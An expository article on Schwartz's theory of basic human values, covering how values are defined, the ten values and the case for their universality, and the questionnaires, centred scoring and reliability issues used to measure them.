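# Schwartz's Theory of Basic Human Values: Definition, Structure, Evidence and Use in Formal Models

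## What social psychologists mean by a value

An employer offers a woman a promotion in another city. She has worked towards it for years, but her father lives nearby and depends on her help several times a week. More facts about the job or her father's health would not remove the difficulty, because she cares about both her own success and the welfare of the people close to her, and she cannot serve both. Social psychologists describe her situation as a conflict between two of her values.

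A value is a desirable goal that applies across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in a person's life. This definition is the starting point of the theory of basic human values developed by Shalom Schwartz, professor emeritus of psychology at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. According to the theory, people in all cultures recognise the same ten broad values (nineteen in a later, finer division), and these values conflict or agree in much the same pattern everywhere. People differ in how much weight they give to each. The woman's two values are both on the list, as achievement and benevolence. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) uses the same pair to illustrate conflict, because seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others who need it.

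Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, calls Schwartz's theory the most widely used account of values in psychology. By 1994 Schwartz and his collaborators had surveyed 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. Schoolteachers or university students made up 83 of those samples, and all the respondents came from literate societies, so the samples were less representative of humanity than the number of countries suggests. In a later overview, *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz puts the number of nations at 67, and Schwartz (2012) counts hundreds of studies in the two decades after the theory's standard statement in 1992.

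Many of these studies report correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two things go together across people. It is near +1 when people who score high on one also tend to score high on the other, near −1 when people who score high on one tend to score low on the other, and near 0 when neither pattern holds. It does not by itself show that either thing causes the other. For example, Schwartz reports a negative correlation between tradition values and support for gay people's freedom to live as they wish. This means only that people who rate tradition as more important tend to agree less with that freedom.

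### From Kluckhohn to Schwartz

For much of the twentieth century, social scientists used the word "value" for almost anything that people want. The Encyclopedia of World Problems collects some of their definitions. For George Lundberg, a thing was a value if people acted to keep it or get more of it. Howard Becker counted any object of any need. Stuart Dodd, as a working test, counted whatever a respondent said he wanted. Under all three definitions, a glass of water is a value to a thirsty person, so a theory of values would have to cover ordinary physical needs.

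In 1951 the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn narrowed the term by defining a value as a conception of the desirable, explicit or implicit, that belongs to an individual or a group and influences the means and ends of action they select. Williams and Albert, in their social science encyclopedia entry *Values*, count this among the more widely accepted definitions. It made two lasting changes. A value became an idea in people's heads rather than the object they wanted, and the idea had to concern what is desirable, which for Kluckhohn was more than what someone happens to desire.

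Gordon Allport brought the concept into the study of individual personality. In 1931 he and Philip Vernon developed one of the first questionnaires on personal values, which measured the relative strength of six interests (theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious). In 1961 he defined a value as a belief "upon which a man acts by preference". Milton Rokeach, who published *The Nature of Human Values* in 1973, gave a more exact definition. As Steinert quotes him, a value is an enduring belief that some way of behaving or some end state of existence is personally or socially preferable to its opposite. Rokeach listed 36 values, half of them end states ("terminal" values) and half ways of behaving ("instrumental" values). He supposed that everyone has all 36 and that the order in which a person ranks them does much to shape who that person is. He placed beliefs about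 oneself at the centre of personality, values in the next layer, and attitudes to particular things further out.

Schwartz adopted most of this. His own definition, which he describes as a modest change to earlier ones, defines a value as a goal, whereas Rokeach had defined it as a belief. He thought the formal definition had by then become fairly uncontroversial, but pointed out that agreeing on what makes something a value does not settle which values there are or how they relate to one another. He meant his theory to answer those two questions. Rohan (2000), in *A Rose by Any Name?*, wrote that definitional inconsistency "has been epidemic" in the field, while Schwartz describes a consensus that had been growing since the 1950s. Both descriptions are partly right, because the theorists Schwartz cites agree on a list of features but disagree about what kind of mental state has them.

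### The features, and what each one excludes

Schwartz has published his list of the features of values more than once, with small differences. The 1994 version had five entries and did not include the link with emotion, which comes first in the later overview. The most recent version, in *Understanding values*, adds that most actions involve several values at once, so the trade-off between them guides what people do. The later versions share the five features below.

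Values are beliefs tied to emotion, so people feel something when a situation activates one of their values. This excludes what Schwartz calls cold ideas. Most people, for example, can believe that Lisbon lies west of Madrid without caring either way. Someone who agrees that everyone should be free to choose how to live, but feels nothing when a neighbour loses that freedom, has an opinion about freedom and perhaps not much of a value. A passing mood is not a value either, because it need not contain any belief.

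Values also refer to desirable goals that people strive to attain. A passionate belief that visitors from space built the pyramids is not a value, because it is not a goal. Objects are not goals either, so they are not values. In ordinary speech a house or a diamond "has value", but Steinert distinguishes this singular sense, a quality of an object, from the plural "values" that most psychologists study. Schwartz adds that these goals serve the interests of some person or group, and that people acquire their values partly from their group's dominant values and partly from their own experiences.

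A value goes beyond particular actions and situations. Honesty, for example, applies to a tax return, a marriage and a game of cards. Anything that concerns only one object or occasion is therefore not a value. A value need not carry equal weight in every situation. Steinert, who revised his account on this point after comments from Schwartz, holds that a value is important in all the situations that have implications for it, and that some situations have none.

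People use their values as standards for choosing and judging actions, policies, other people and events, and for justifying themselves. A craving for sugar can also lead someone to act, but it gives them no reason to think worse of a person who prefers salt. Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, notes that a value system is a set of criteria for judging behaviour, not a description of how people behave. For example, someone who sometimes lies may still value honesty.

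Finally, values have an order of importance, so a value is not something a person simply has or lacks. Most people in the position of the woman with the job offer would care about both success and family, but they would differ in which they put first. Rokeach assumed that any value can be ranked above or below any other, whereas Schwartz allows that two may be equally important to someone. He also holds that the order of importance distinguishes values from attitudes and norms. This seems the weakest of his contrasts, since people also hold some attitudes more firmly than others. It is more convincing as the claim that a person's value priorities form a system that characterises the person.

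Schwartz writes that security and independence are values, while thirst and a preference for blue ties are not. He doesn't explain why, though the reasons are easy to infer. Thirst is a strong motive, but it requires no belief, ends with a drink, and isn't a standard people use to evaluate governments. A preference for blue ties does involve an evaluation, but only of one kind of object, so it doesn't help people make decisions about schools or friendships. Security qualifies as a value because people believe it is worth having, feel its loss, pursue it at home and in foreign policy, judge leaders by it, and give it more or less weight against other things, such as independence.

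### Needs, attitudes, norms, traits and goals

Williams and Albert explain that a need, such as thirst, comes from a deficiency or disruption. The body lacks water, so the person must drink. Schwartz thinks values grow out of needs, because people who live together have to put their requirements into words before they can pursue them jointly. The resulting value is an idea, which the need itself is not. Values can also produce needs. Someone who values fine craftsmanship can come to need to do good work, and feel wretched when he doesn't.

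An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something specific. A woman's approval of a new cycle lane in her street is an attitude. The value behind it may be concern for nature, though her neighbour may approve of the same lane because he wants his children to be safe. According to a proposal for the European Social Survey (2023), a recurring survey of European populations, surveys usually measured values with sets of attitude questions about religion, morality, politics or work, in part because researchers had no comprehensive theory of the underlying motivations. This practice is circular, because values measured by a person's opinions on a policy cannot then explain those opinions.

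Norms are rules for how particular people should act in given circumstances. Williams and Albert give the example that a teacher must not show favouritism in grading. Several values can support that rule, including equality, honesty and humanitarianism, and equality also supports many other rules, such as those between husband and wife or between brothers. Two societies can therefore share a value but differ in their norms. Oyserman observes that both may prize achievement but disagree entirely about what to achieve, how, and when it is proper to try. Williams and Albert accept that a sufficiently general norm is hard to tell from a value. "Be honest" has the form of a rule, but it gives little guidance until somebody specifies what counts as honest in which circumstances.

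A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way. Traits describe what people are like, while values describe what they consider important, so a person's values can differ from their traits. An impulsive man, for example, may value self-discipline highly because he knows he lacks it. Steinert distinguishes the two by how people talk about their actions. People may explain an action by a trait ("I'm impulsive"), but to justify it they look for a reason, and they see their values as reasons.

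Specific goals are the hardest concept to distinguish from values, because Schwartz defines values as goals. Passing a driving test in June is a specific goal, which a person can reach. She may want the licence because she values independence, which is never completed. The psychologist Kurt Lewin drew a sharper line in 1951 and denied that values have the character of goals at all. In his example, nobody tries to "reach" fairness; fairness guides what people do, and their aims in each situation follow from it. Schwartz can accept nearly all of this, because he uses "goal" to cover abstract ends that can never be completed, and he treats the projects and tasks of daily life as expressions of values in particular domains. The two disagree mostly about the word, although Lewin's usage is a useful reminder that nobody can observe a value being attained as they can observe a pass mark.

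### Belief or motive?

Allport and Rokeach called values beliefs. Schwartz defines them as goals, and in his list of their features he describes them as both beliefs and a motivational construct. Williams and Albert, following Kluckhohn, state that values are not motives, because many different motives can strengthen a person's commitment to one value. For example, a soldier may be loyal out of affection, fear of disgrace and habit at once, and his loyalty does not reduce to any of them.

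It matters whether a value is a belief or a motive. Suppose a man sincerely says that protecting nature is among the most important things in his life, but never gives up even one car journey for it. If a value is a belief, he has the value and fails to act on it, whereas if it is a motive, his conduct is evidence that he hardly has it. Schwartz's definition combines the two. He defines a value as a belief that some end is worth pursuing, and holding that belief is supposed to move the person towards that end. This definition is reasonable, provided that nobody takes it as proof that values do move people. Evidence about behaviour is needed to establish how far people are moved by the things they sincerely call important.

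A good argument may not change a value, even when values are treated as beliefs. Kluckhohn wrote that showing people that a value is logically invalid never alters it straight away, because feeling is part of it.

### Must a person be conscious of a value?

In 1994 Schwartz described values as representing human requirements "in the form of conscious goals". In his recent summary, he writes that the impact of values on everyday decisions is rarely conscious, and that people become aware of their values when an action they are considering has conflicting implications for different values they cherish. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns whether people can recognise and state what they value, and the second concerns whether they have it in mind while they act. The woman in the opening example may have visited her father for ten years without thinking about benevolence before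 the job offer made her think about it.

Kluckhohn had already allowed for implicit values, provided that an observer could put them into words and the person could agree or disagree with the wording. Habits and drives that nobody could express this way do not count as values. This condition suits questionnaire research, which depends on people's ability to report their values. However, Oyserman warns that this ability is uncertain and that respondents may give the answers they expect the questioner to like.

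She adds that a value affects judgment only when something brings it to mind, though it can do so without becoming an explicit part of the decision. In the research she reviews, people who value loyalty and authority trust their government more on defence spending, where those values seem relevant, but not on health care. So a sincere, stable and easily stated value can still have no effect on a given choice if nothing in the situation brings it to mind.

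### Desired, or worthy of desire?

The word "desirable" can describe either what people want or what they think they ought to want, and Kluckhohn's definition of a value uses the second meaning. He observed that all cultures contain people who blame themselves for some of their wants. A man who goes to church on Sunday morning, although he would much rather start his golf game early, finds churchgoing desirable in Kluckhohn's sense.

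Kluckhohn used spinach as a borderline case between a preference and a value. If Smith merely likes spinach better than broccoli, he has a preference, but if he defends the choice by talking about vitamins, Kluckhohn was prepared to call it one of Smith's values. Schwartz's features make the case clearer, because spinach is too specific to be a value however Smith defends it. The value is health, and Smith's opinion of spinach is an attitude that expresses it.

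Williams and Albert object that Kluckhohn's view is "highly socialized". If values exist to restrain impulses for the good of the personality and the group, then purely hedonic values, the pursuit of pleasure for its own sake, cannot exist. This is a difficulty for anyone who combines Kluckhohn's wording with Schwartz's theory, because Schwartz's ten values include hedonism and power, which covers dominance over other people. Neither is obviously something a person morally ought to want.

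The two are consistent only if "desirable" means worth wanting, on whatever grounds, in the view of the person concerned. Kluckhohn himself included aesthetic as well as moral judgments in the desirable. On this reading, a smoker who craves a cigarette but despises the craving does not thereby value pleasure. Someone who considers enjoyment an important part of a good life and plans her weeks around it does value pleasure, even if she feels no duty to pursue it. This reading also separates the claim that a person values something from the claim that the thing is valuable, which the word "value" tends to blur. Kluckhohn noted that the sentence "This is a value for me" states a fact about the speaker. It can be true of someone who values dominance over others, whether or not dominance is worth anything.

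## The ten basic values and the argument for their universality

Schwartz distinguishes the ten basic values by the type of goal each expresses. He traces each type to one or more of three requirements that he thinks every individual and society must meet: the needs of individuals as biological organisms, the conditions for coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare needs of groups. The table below follows Schwartz's 1994 article and shortens these to "organism", "interaction" and "group".

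| Basic value | Central goal | Value items | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently: choosing, creating, exploring | creativity, freedom, curious | organism, interaction |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | daring, a varied life | organism |
| Hedonism | Pleasure and gratification of the senses for oneself | pleasure, enjoying life | organism |
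| Achievement | Personal success through showing competence by social standards | successful, capable, ambitious | interaction, group |
| Power | Status and prestige, and control over people and resources | social power, authority, wealth | interaction, group |
| Security | Safety, harmony and stability of society, relationships and self | national security, social order, clean | organism, interaction, group |
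| Conformity | Holding back actions and impulses that might harm or upset others or break social norms | politeness, obedient, honouring parents and elders | interaction, group |
| Tradition | Respecting and accepting the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | humble, devout, accepting my portion in life | group |
| Benevolence | Protecting and improving the welfare of people one is often in contact with | helpful, honest, forgiving | organism, interaction, group |
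| Universalism | Understanding, tolerating and protecting all people and nature | equality, social justice, protecting the environment | organism, group |

An item represents a basic value when acting on it or attaining it promotes that value's central goal. Politeness, for example, represents conformity because polite people hold back remarks that would offend, and the goal of conformity is this kind of restraint.

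### Telling similar values apart

Suppose an accountant stays late to help a colleague finish a report. If she does it because she cares how he gets on, she is acting on benevolence. If she would rather go home but their manager expects staff to help each other, she is acting on conformity. She may also want the office to see how good she is at the work (achievement), or want a say in his project (power). Or she may dislike owing him a favour, which Schwartz would count under security because "reciprocation of favours" is one of that value's items.

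A single act may have several of these motives. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, gives the example of churchgoing, which might express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but conflict somewhat with hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. An observer therefore can't infer a person's values from a single act, and the definitions have to distinguish motives that often lead to the same conduct.

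Benevolence and conformity both support cooperation. In his overview, Schwartz distinguishes them by motive. Benevolent people have an internal reason to cooperate, whereas people who cooperate out of conformity want to avoid bad consequences for themselves. A rough test is whether the accountant would still help if nobody could find out she had refused.

Benevolence is concern for the welfare of the people someone deals with often, while universalism is concern for the welfare of everyone and of nature. The difference would matter if the accountant sat on a hiring panel and her colleague's son applied for the job. Her concern for her colleague would be a reason to favour the son, but her concern for equality would be a reason to give a better-qualified stranger the same chance.

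Power and achievement both involve the esteem of others. People who value achievement want to show that they perform well in their actual dealings with others, while people who value power want to gain or keep a dominant position in the wider social system. A surgeon who values achievement may want admiration for her operations, while one who values power may want to run the hospital even if he never operates again. The items do not follow this distinction perfectly. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) admit in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* that "influential", an achievement item, is closer to the definition of power. They also removed competence from the definition of achievement, leaving only the wish to be judged successful by others. On their account, a pianist who practises alone to meet her own standards is closer to self-direction.

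Tradition and conformity are the hardest pair to separate, because both involve submitting to expectations that come from society. For Schwartz, conformity means submitting to people such as parents, teachers and bosses, whose expectations can change, while tradition means submitting to religious and cultural customs, whose demands were settled in the past. The two conflict when a boss asks a devout employee to work on a holy day. Schwartz adds that he keeps the two values separate because of empirical findings, so the distinction rests on data rather than on the three requirements.

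### From requirements to values

Schwartz never sets out his case for universality as a formal argument, but its steps are clear enough to list.

1. Every individual and every society has to cope with the three requirements.
2. People cope with them together, so they have to turn the requirements into goals that they can name and discuss.
3. These goals fall into ten kinds, each with its own motivation.
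4. People in every society should therefore recognise the ten kinds.

The conclusion is that people everywhere recognise these values, which does not imply that they all find power important or that power is good. Schwartz's first questionnaire let respondents mark an item as opposed to their values, because people in one culture may reject a goal that people in another desire. Someone who marks "social power" this way does not find it desirable, so by Schwartz's definition it is not one of her values, but she still recognises the goal and can tell it apart from the others.

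Schwartz derives conformity from two of the requirements. People cannot interact smoothly if each of them acts on every impulse, and a group whose members keep hurting one another will not last. Both requirements therefore call for self-restraint. People have to ask this restraint of each other and teach it to their children, so they need words for it, such as "politeness", "obedience" and "self-discipline". These words name different habits but share the central goal of not upsetting others or breaking their expectations. Since no society can do without such restraint, people in every society should recognise conformity as a value.

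Schwartz derives self-direction partly from an organism's need for mastery, meaning the ability to understand and control its surroundings. This is easy to accept, since small children insist on doing things themselves before anyone has taught them to value it. He also derives it from "the interaction requirements of autonomy and independence", which is less obvious, because coordination seems to require obedience more than independence. A plausible explanation is that joint work depends on people who can act without instructions. A hunter who has lost sight of the others must decide for himself which way to turn. People who rely on each other in this way have reason to discuss and encourage independence, curiosity and choosing one's own goals. The derivation is still looser than the one for conformity, because a group would fall apart without any restraint but could probably survive with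 very little independence among most of its members.

Hedonism and stimulation come only from the organism's needs, so it may seem odd that societies would describe either as worth pursuing. In his proposal for the European Social Survey, Schwartz cites an argument he and the psychologist Anat Bardi made that inborn needs and temperaments limit what a group can teach its members. Parents and teachers therefore have to accept some pleasure-seeking and thrill-seeking, even when it disturbs social life.

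### Do the requirements fix the list?

All people almost certainly face the three requirements, since any lasting society has to keep its members alive, get them to cooperate and hold itself together. But requirements this general are compatible with many different lists of values.

The ten values have only six different combinations of sources, as the last column of the table shows. Power, achievement and conformity all come from interaction and group survival, hedonism and stimulation share a single source, and benevolence and security both come from all three. The requirements therefore cannot explain why power and conformity, which have the same sources, are two values and not one. Schwartz has to distinguish them by their goals, which requires a separate judgement about motivation.

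Schwartz and his colleagues have based lists of eight, ten and nineteen values on the same three requirements. In *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values*, Schwartz and Bilsky (1987) used them to arrive at eight kinds of value: enjoyment, security, social power, achievement, self-direction, prosocial, restrictive conformity and maturity. Stimulation, tradition and universalism were not on that list under those names. By 1994 maturity was no longer a separate value, and Schwartz treated wisdom as the mature side of universalism. When Schwartz and colleagues later divided the values into nineteen, they wrote that these too were grounded in the three requirements.

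The requirements could probably support other basic values. Coordinated interaction depends heavily on fair exchange, so someone starting from that requirement might well propose fairness as a basic value. Schwartz divides fairness among three values, with "reciprocation of favours" under security, "honest" under benevolence and "social justice" under universalism. His division may be better, but the requirements don't show that it is. He also doubted whether they yield a value for finding meaning in life, which others might consider as basic a human need as novelty.

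The step from requirements to goals also has a gap. Everyone needs sleep, and households have to coordinate around it, yet sleep is not one of the ten values. Schwartz could reply that it falls under security, which includes health. But if the values are that broad, almost any need would fit under one of them, so the fit is weak evidence for the list.

Schwartz can answer much of this because he never claimed that the number of values was fixed. In 1992 he called his division "arbitrary" and said that a better one might replace it. In his view the values shade into one another as colours do, in a circular order described in a later section. People with normal colour vision can see the same range of colours even if their languages divide it differently. This reply is persuasive, but it changes what is supposed to be universal. It supports the claim that people's goals cover the same range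 everywhere, with the ten values as a convenient way of dividing it, but gives much less support to the claim that people everywhere recognise exactly these ten.

### Did the derivation come before the data?

Schwartz arrived at the ten values through a mix of theory and data. Finding them in dozens of countries is therefore weaker evidence for his premises than it would be if he had first derived the values from the three requirements alone.

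Schwartz writes that the ten values cover the categories he found in earlier theories of values, in questionnaires from different cultures, and in religious and philosophical discussions. He therefore knew a good deal about what people value when he derived his list. de Wet (2022) notes that he at first drew heavily on Rokeach's theory and lists of values. Schwartz confirmed this in *I’ve built a good mousetrap and people come to use it*, an interview with Sanderson (2017). He used most of Rokeach's items and then added what was missing, above all tradition, which he said Rokeach had left out "like a good American in the 1970s". He recalled that he and his contemporaries had been sure as students that religion was dying, but they turned out to be wrong. This suggests that Schwartz added tradition because he noticed how much it mattered to people. The argument that groups need shared customs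 to survive explains its place on the list, but that argument had been available all along.

The history of the power value supports the derivation better. Schwartz and Bilsky included social power among the eight kinds of values they derived in 1987. They tested their theory on 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany, using Rokeach's 36 values, which left power out, and the other seven kinds emerged. In *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990), they examined data from Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States. The same seven kinds appeared in every sample, and social power appeared in Hong Kong, the only place where they studied it. They had therefore derived social power before they had evidence for it, but this is only one value, tested in one place.

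A derivation made with the data in view can still be a good explanation. If people everywhere do distinguish these ten goals, the three requirements are a sensible account of why. But such a derivation adds little independent evidence that they do, so the case for universality has to rest mainly on later surveys.

### The condition on universalism

Schwartz attaches a condition to universalism that he does not attach to the other nine values. He holds that it emerges when people come into contact with others outside their extended primary group, recognise that groups depend on one another, and become aware that natural resources are scarce. Presumably, concern for strangers and nature then becomes necessary for survival, because treating outsiders as worthless could lead to war and using up those resources would deprive people of what they live on.

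It follows that a small, isolated group with plenty of land might not recognise universalism. The three requirements would still apply to its members, but they would have only nine of the ten values. For a value to be universal, it therefore needs the right circumstances as well as a universal requirement. Those circumstances exist in nearly every society today, so universalism may be universal now even if it was not for most of human history. Schwartz's surveys cannot settle this because all his respondents came from literate societies.

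Other values may need a condition too. Two of the items for power are wealth and authority, and foragers who store nothing and have no official positions would have little use for either. Schwartz could reply that they still compete for prestige, which is also part of power. But once he allows that one value depends on how people live, he needs a reason to think the others do not.

### Do people tell the ten values apart?

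To test for the ten basic values, Schwartz had respondents in 97 samples rate 56 value items. For each sample, he drew a map that placed items with similar patterns of ratings close together, and looked for a separate region for each value. A region counted if he had assigned at least 70% of its items to that value beforehand.

All ten values had their own regions in 29% of the samples. The most common result, in 39%, was that eight values had their own regions and the other two shared one. Achievement and power had their own regions most often, in 94% and 92% of samples respectively, so respondents seem to have distinguished these two values with little trouble. Benevolence had its own region in 63% of samples and conformity in 60%.

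Values usually blended with ones that the theory places next to them. If a joint region with a neighbour also counts as a success, the figure for every value rises to at least 94%. Schwartz considers these higher figures the better estimate, because most of the blending seems to be random variation. They are good evidence that respondents' ratings follow the broad pattern he predicted, but weaker evidence that people recognise all ten values, because a region that mixes conformity with tradition does not show that people distinguish the two.

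Later researchers tested the list with confirmatory factor analysis, a statistical check on whether answers fall into the groups a theory predicts. Knoppen (2009) reports in *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values* that the first such tests separated the ten values poorly. Knoppen hypothesized that the values themselves did not cause the overlap, which would make it partly a product of the questionnaires.

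## How people's values are measured

Knoppen suggests that the questionnaires cause part of the overlap between values, so it matters what respondents do when they complete one. Most of the evidence on Schwartz's theory comes from two questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), people rate named values as guiding principles in their lives. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), they read short descriptions of other people and say how similar each person is to them.

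### Named values and portraits

The version of the SVS that Schwartz described in 1994 has 56 items, of which 52 measure the ten basic values and four measure a possible eleventh, spirituality. The first 30 are nouns, like Rokeach's terminal values, and the other 26 are adjectives, like his instrumental ones. Each item has a short explanation, such as "correcting injustice, care for the weak" for "social justice". Respondents rate every item on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance), where 0 means not important, 3 important and 6 very important. A person's score for a basic value is the average rating of its items.

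Respondents first choose and rate the most and least important values in each list, then rate the rest. This gives them fixed points on the scale. Without this step, someone who gave the first value a 7 would have no higher number left for a value that mattered more to her.

The SVS is abstract, and people with little or no schooling find it difficult. Schwartz and his colleagues designed the PVQ to be easier, and simplified its language until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. One portrait used to measure power begins "It is important to him to be rich" and goes on to describe him as wanting a lot of money and expensive things. The questionnaire never mentions values, and respondents tick one of six boxes for each portrait, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all".

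Schwartz has respondents compare the person in the portrait to themselves, rather than the reverse. A woman who started from herself might think of her job, age and sense of humour, find none of them in the portrait, and overlook the goal she shares with the person it describes.

Schwartz checked whether the two questionnaires measure the same things by comparing the scores of Israeli students who completed both. The correlation between a value's two scores ranged from 0.44 for conformity to 0.70 for stimulation. Each was higher than that value's correlations with any different value on the other questionnaire. This is good evidence that the two questionnaires measure similar motives, though the correlation for conformity is low enough that a study's results could depend on which one it used.

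The main versions differ in length and wording:

| Questionnaire | Number of items | Items per value | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 56, later 57 | 2 to 8 for each of ten values (1994) | Named values |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | 3 or more for each of ten values | Two-sentence portraits |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | 2 for each of ten values, 3 for universalism | Two-sentence portraits |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | 3 for each of nineteen values | One-sentence portraits |
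| New European Social Survey scale | 20 | 1 for each of nineteen values, 2 for achievement | One-sentence portraits |

The European Social Survey used the 21-item version in its first eleven rounds. Critics often objected that its portraits were double-barrelled, meaning that each contained two statements but allowed only one answer. A portrait for conformity, for example, described someone who thinks people should do what they are told and should also follow rules when nobody is watching. A respondent who keeps every rule but resents taking orders cannot answer accurately. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement that the survey introduced in its twelfth round (2025–26). The new conformity portrait mentions only never violating "rules or regulations". The new scores are not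 directly comparable with the old ones, so the change interrupts a series of more than twenty years.

In interviews with 21 people in Germany, some Ukrainian refugees said the war had changed them and asked whether to answer as they were before it or as they were now, so the researchers added the word "now" to the instructions.

### Rating or ranking?

Rokeach had people rank values, but Schwartz chose to have people rate them instead, partly for practical reasons. With ratings, researchers can add items from a local culture without affecting how people rate the others, and can use a wider range of statistics. Ratings also allow ties. In a ranking, a woman who cares equally about her health and about social order has to put one above the other, even if she has never thought of them as competing. A ranking also doesn't show whether she opposes the value she puts last or merely likes it less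 than the others.

Schwartz also argues that rating is closer than ranking to how people make decisions. He thinks people are only loosely aware of conflicts between their values when they choose, and often avoid comparing those values directly. He acknowledges that Ball-Rokeach and Loges disagreed with him in the same journal issue. A supporter of ranking could reply that values matter most when they compete. If the woman with the job offer rated both success and family as supremely important, her ratings wouldn't help predict her decision.

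Critics of ratings also note that some people tend to give high ratings whatever the question, and that some give answers that make them look good. *A Lognormal Ipsative Model for Multidimensional Compositional Items* lists both problems among the weaknesses of rating scales for personality and values. One remedy is forced choice, in which respondents choose between statements that are about equally flattering. According to *Development of a Forced-Choice Personality Inventory via Thurstonian Item Response Theory (TIRT)*, this reduces bias and is easier than rating each statement separately. The paper cites a study of schoolchildren in which a forced-choice personality test was more reliable than a rating version.

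A drawback of forced choice is that, under traditional scoring, giving a point to one trait means withholding it from another. Researchers can therefore tell that someone puts benevolence above power, but not whether she cares more about benevolence than her neighbour does. *Study Protocol on Intentional Distortion in Personality Assessment* describes newer statistical models that can estimate scores comparable between people. Researchers have also applied a related method, the best-worst scale, to Schwartz's values.

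### Centred scores

Schwartz collects ratings but usually analyses them in a way that makes them more like rankings. He does this partly because some people rate almost everything as highly important while others stay near the middle of the scale, and he thinks this difference mostly reflects how they use the scale. He also holds that trade-offs between values guide behaviour, so he looks at how important each value is compared with the person's other values.

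The usual correction is the centred score:

centred score = mean rating of the items for one value − mean rating of all value items

GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centred scores for comparing people's or groups' priorities and for correlating values with other variables. Suppose two people complete the PVQ, with 6 for "very much like me" and 1 for "not like me at all":

| | Benevolence | Power | Mean of all items | Centred benevolence | Centred power |
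|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Respondent B | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | +0.8 | −1.2 |

A rates both values 1.5 points higher than B does, but A's overall mean rating is also 1.5 points higher. Their centred scores on these two values are therefore identical, which means they give them the same priority.

Centring can also reverse the order of two people. If a third respondent rated benevolence 5.0 with an overall mean of 5.2, her centred score would be −0.2. She rated benevolence higher than B did, but B's centred score is one point higher. Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, showed this with invented test results. One person scored 58 on an attribute and another scored 50, but after Clemans adjusted everyone's scores to add up to the same total, the first person had 23.5 and the second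 had 29.2. A high centred score for benevolence therefore means that the person puts benevolence above most of their other values, not that they care about it more than other people do.

Ratings still differ from rankings after centring, because they allow ties and show how far apart two values are. Researchers can also leave ratings uncentred to keep each person's overall rating level, which rankings never record.

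### What centring costs

If each value has the same number of items, a person's ten centred scores add up to zero, so any one of them can be calculated from the other nine. This dependence affects correlations between the values even if it has nothing to do with what people care about.

To see how much, suppose there are *k* centred scores, each with variance *s*², and the average correlation between pairs is *r*. The variance of their sum is *ks*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*rs*². The sum is zero for everybody, so its variance is also zero. Dividing by *ks*² gives 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* = 0, so *r* = −1/(*k* − 1). *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* gives the same formula for any set of scores with a fixed total.

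For ten values the average correlation is therefore −1/9, or about −0.11. This figure is only approximate for the 21-item PVQ, because universalism has an extra item. The average would be the same if everyone answered at random, so a correlation of −0.1 between two centred values is no evidence that they conflict. The formula fixes only the average, so it can't explain why some pairs of values have strong negative correlations while others have positive ones.

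Centring also changes how values correlate with other variables. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) compared raw and centred scores for 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. Before centring, all ten values correlated positively with optimism about the future. After centring, six of the correlations were negative, and the correlation for benevolence fell from 0.15 to −0.01. Both figures for benevolence are valid because they measure different things. People who rated benevolence highly were slightly more optimistic, but people who rated it above their other values were not.

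Centring removes noise if a person's average rating reflects only a habit of ticking high boxes. Borg and Bardi suggest that the average may also show how much people are guided by values in general. In their data, it correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself, but only 0.07 with attending religious services. This pattern fits their suggestion, but a habit of agreeing could also produce some of it, because respondents reported their optimism and feelings about themselves on scales from "disagree" to "agree".

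Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre scores. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, reached a similar conclusion using simulated data, in which the true scores are known. Centring usually recovered the true scores better when something other than values had raised or lowered all of a person's ratings, but not when the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated. Either choice could bias the results. Centred scores suit questions about priorities, while raw scores suit questions about how strongly people endorse a value. If a result appears with only one type of score, a study should report the results for both.

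### Reliability

Cronbach's alpha is a common measure of reliability, or how consistent a questionnaire's results are. It normally lies between 0 and 1, and it is higher when a value has more items and when those items correlate more closely with each other. In Schwartz's Israeli student sample, alpha ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 for the SVS and from 0.37 to 0.79 for an early PVQ with two to four items per value. Psychologists often want an alpha of at least 0.7, but alpha was lower for most of the values.

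Short scales make low reliability hard to avoid. If two items correlate at 0.25, their alpha is about 0.40, whereas six items with the same correlation would have an alpha of about 0.67. The 21-item PVQ has only two items for nine of the ten values, and Schwartz admitted when he proposed it that he did not know what level of reliability to require of such short scales. Low reliability weakens observed correlations. If a value has a true correlation of 0.30 with an accurately measured behaviour, a scale with a reliability of 0.40 will show a correlation of only about 0.19.

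Schwartz defends his items by saying that he chose them to cover different parts of a value, not to repeat one idea. For example, power includes both wealth and authority, and some people want only one of them. Results from people who took the PVQ twice support him. Tradition had the lowest alpha, 0.37, but its scores correlated at 0.81 over two weeks in Israel and 0.80 over six weeks in Germany. Its items seem to measure somewhat different things, but people answer each item consistently. Across all ten values, these correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. They show that answers are fairly stable, but not that the items for a value belong together.

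Researchers who need more reliable scores can combine neighbouring values into the four higher-order values. There is more reason to do this with the new European Social Survey scale, because it has only one item each for stimulation, hedonism and tradition, and alpha can't be calculated from a single item.

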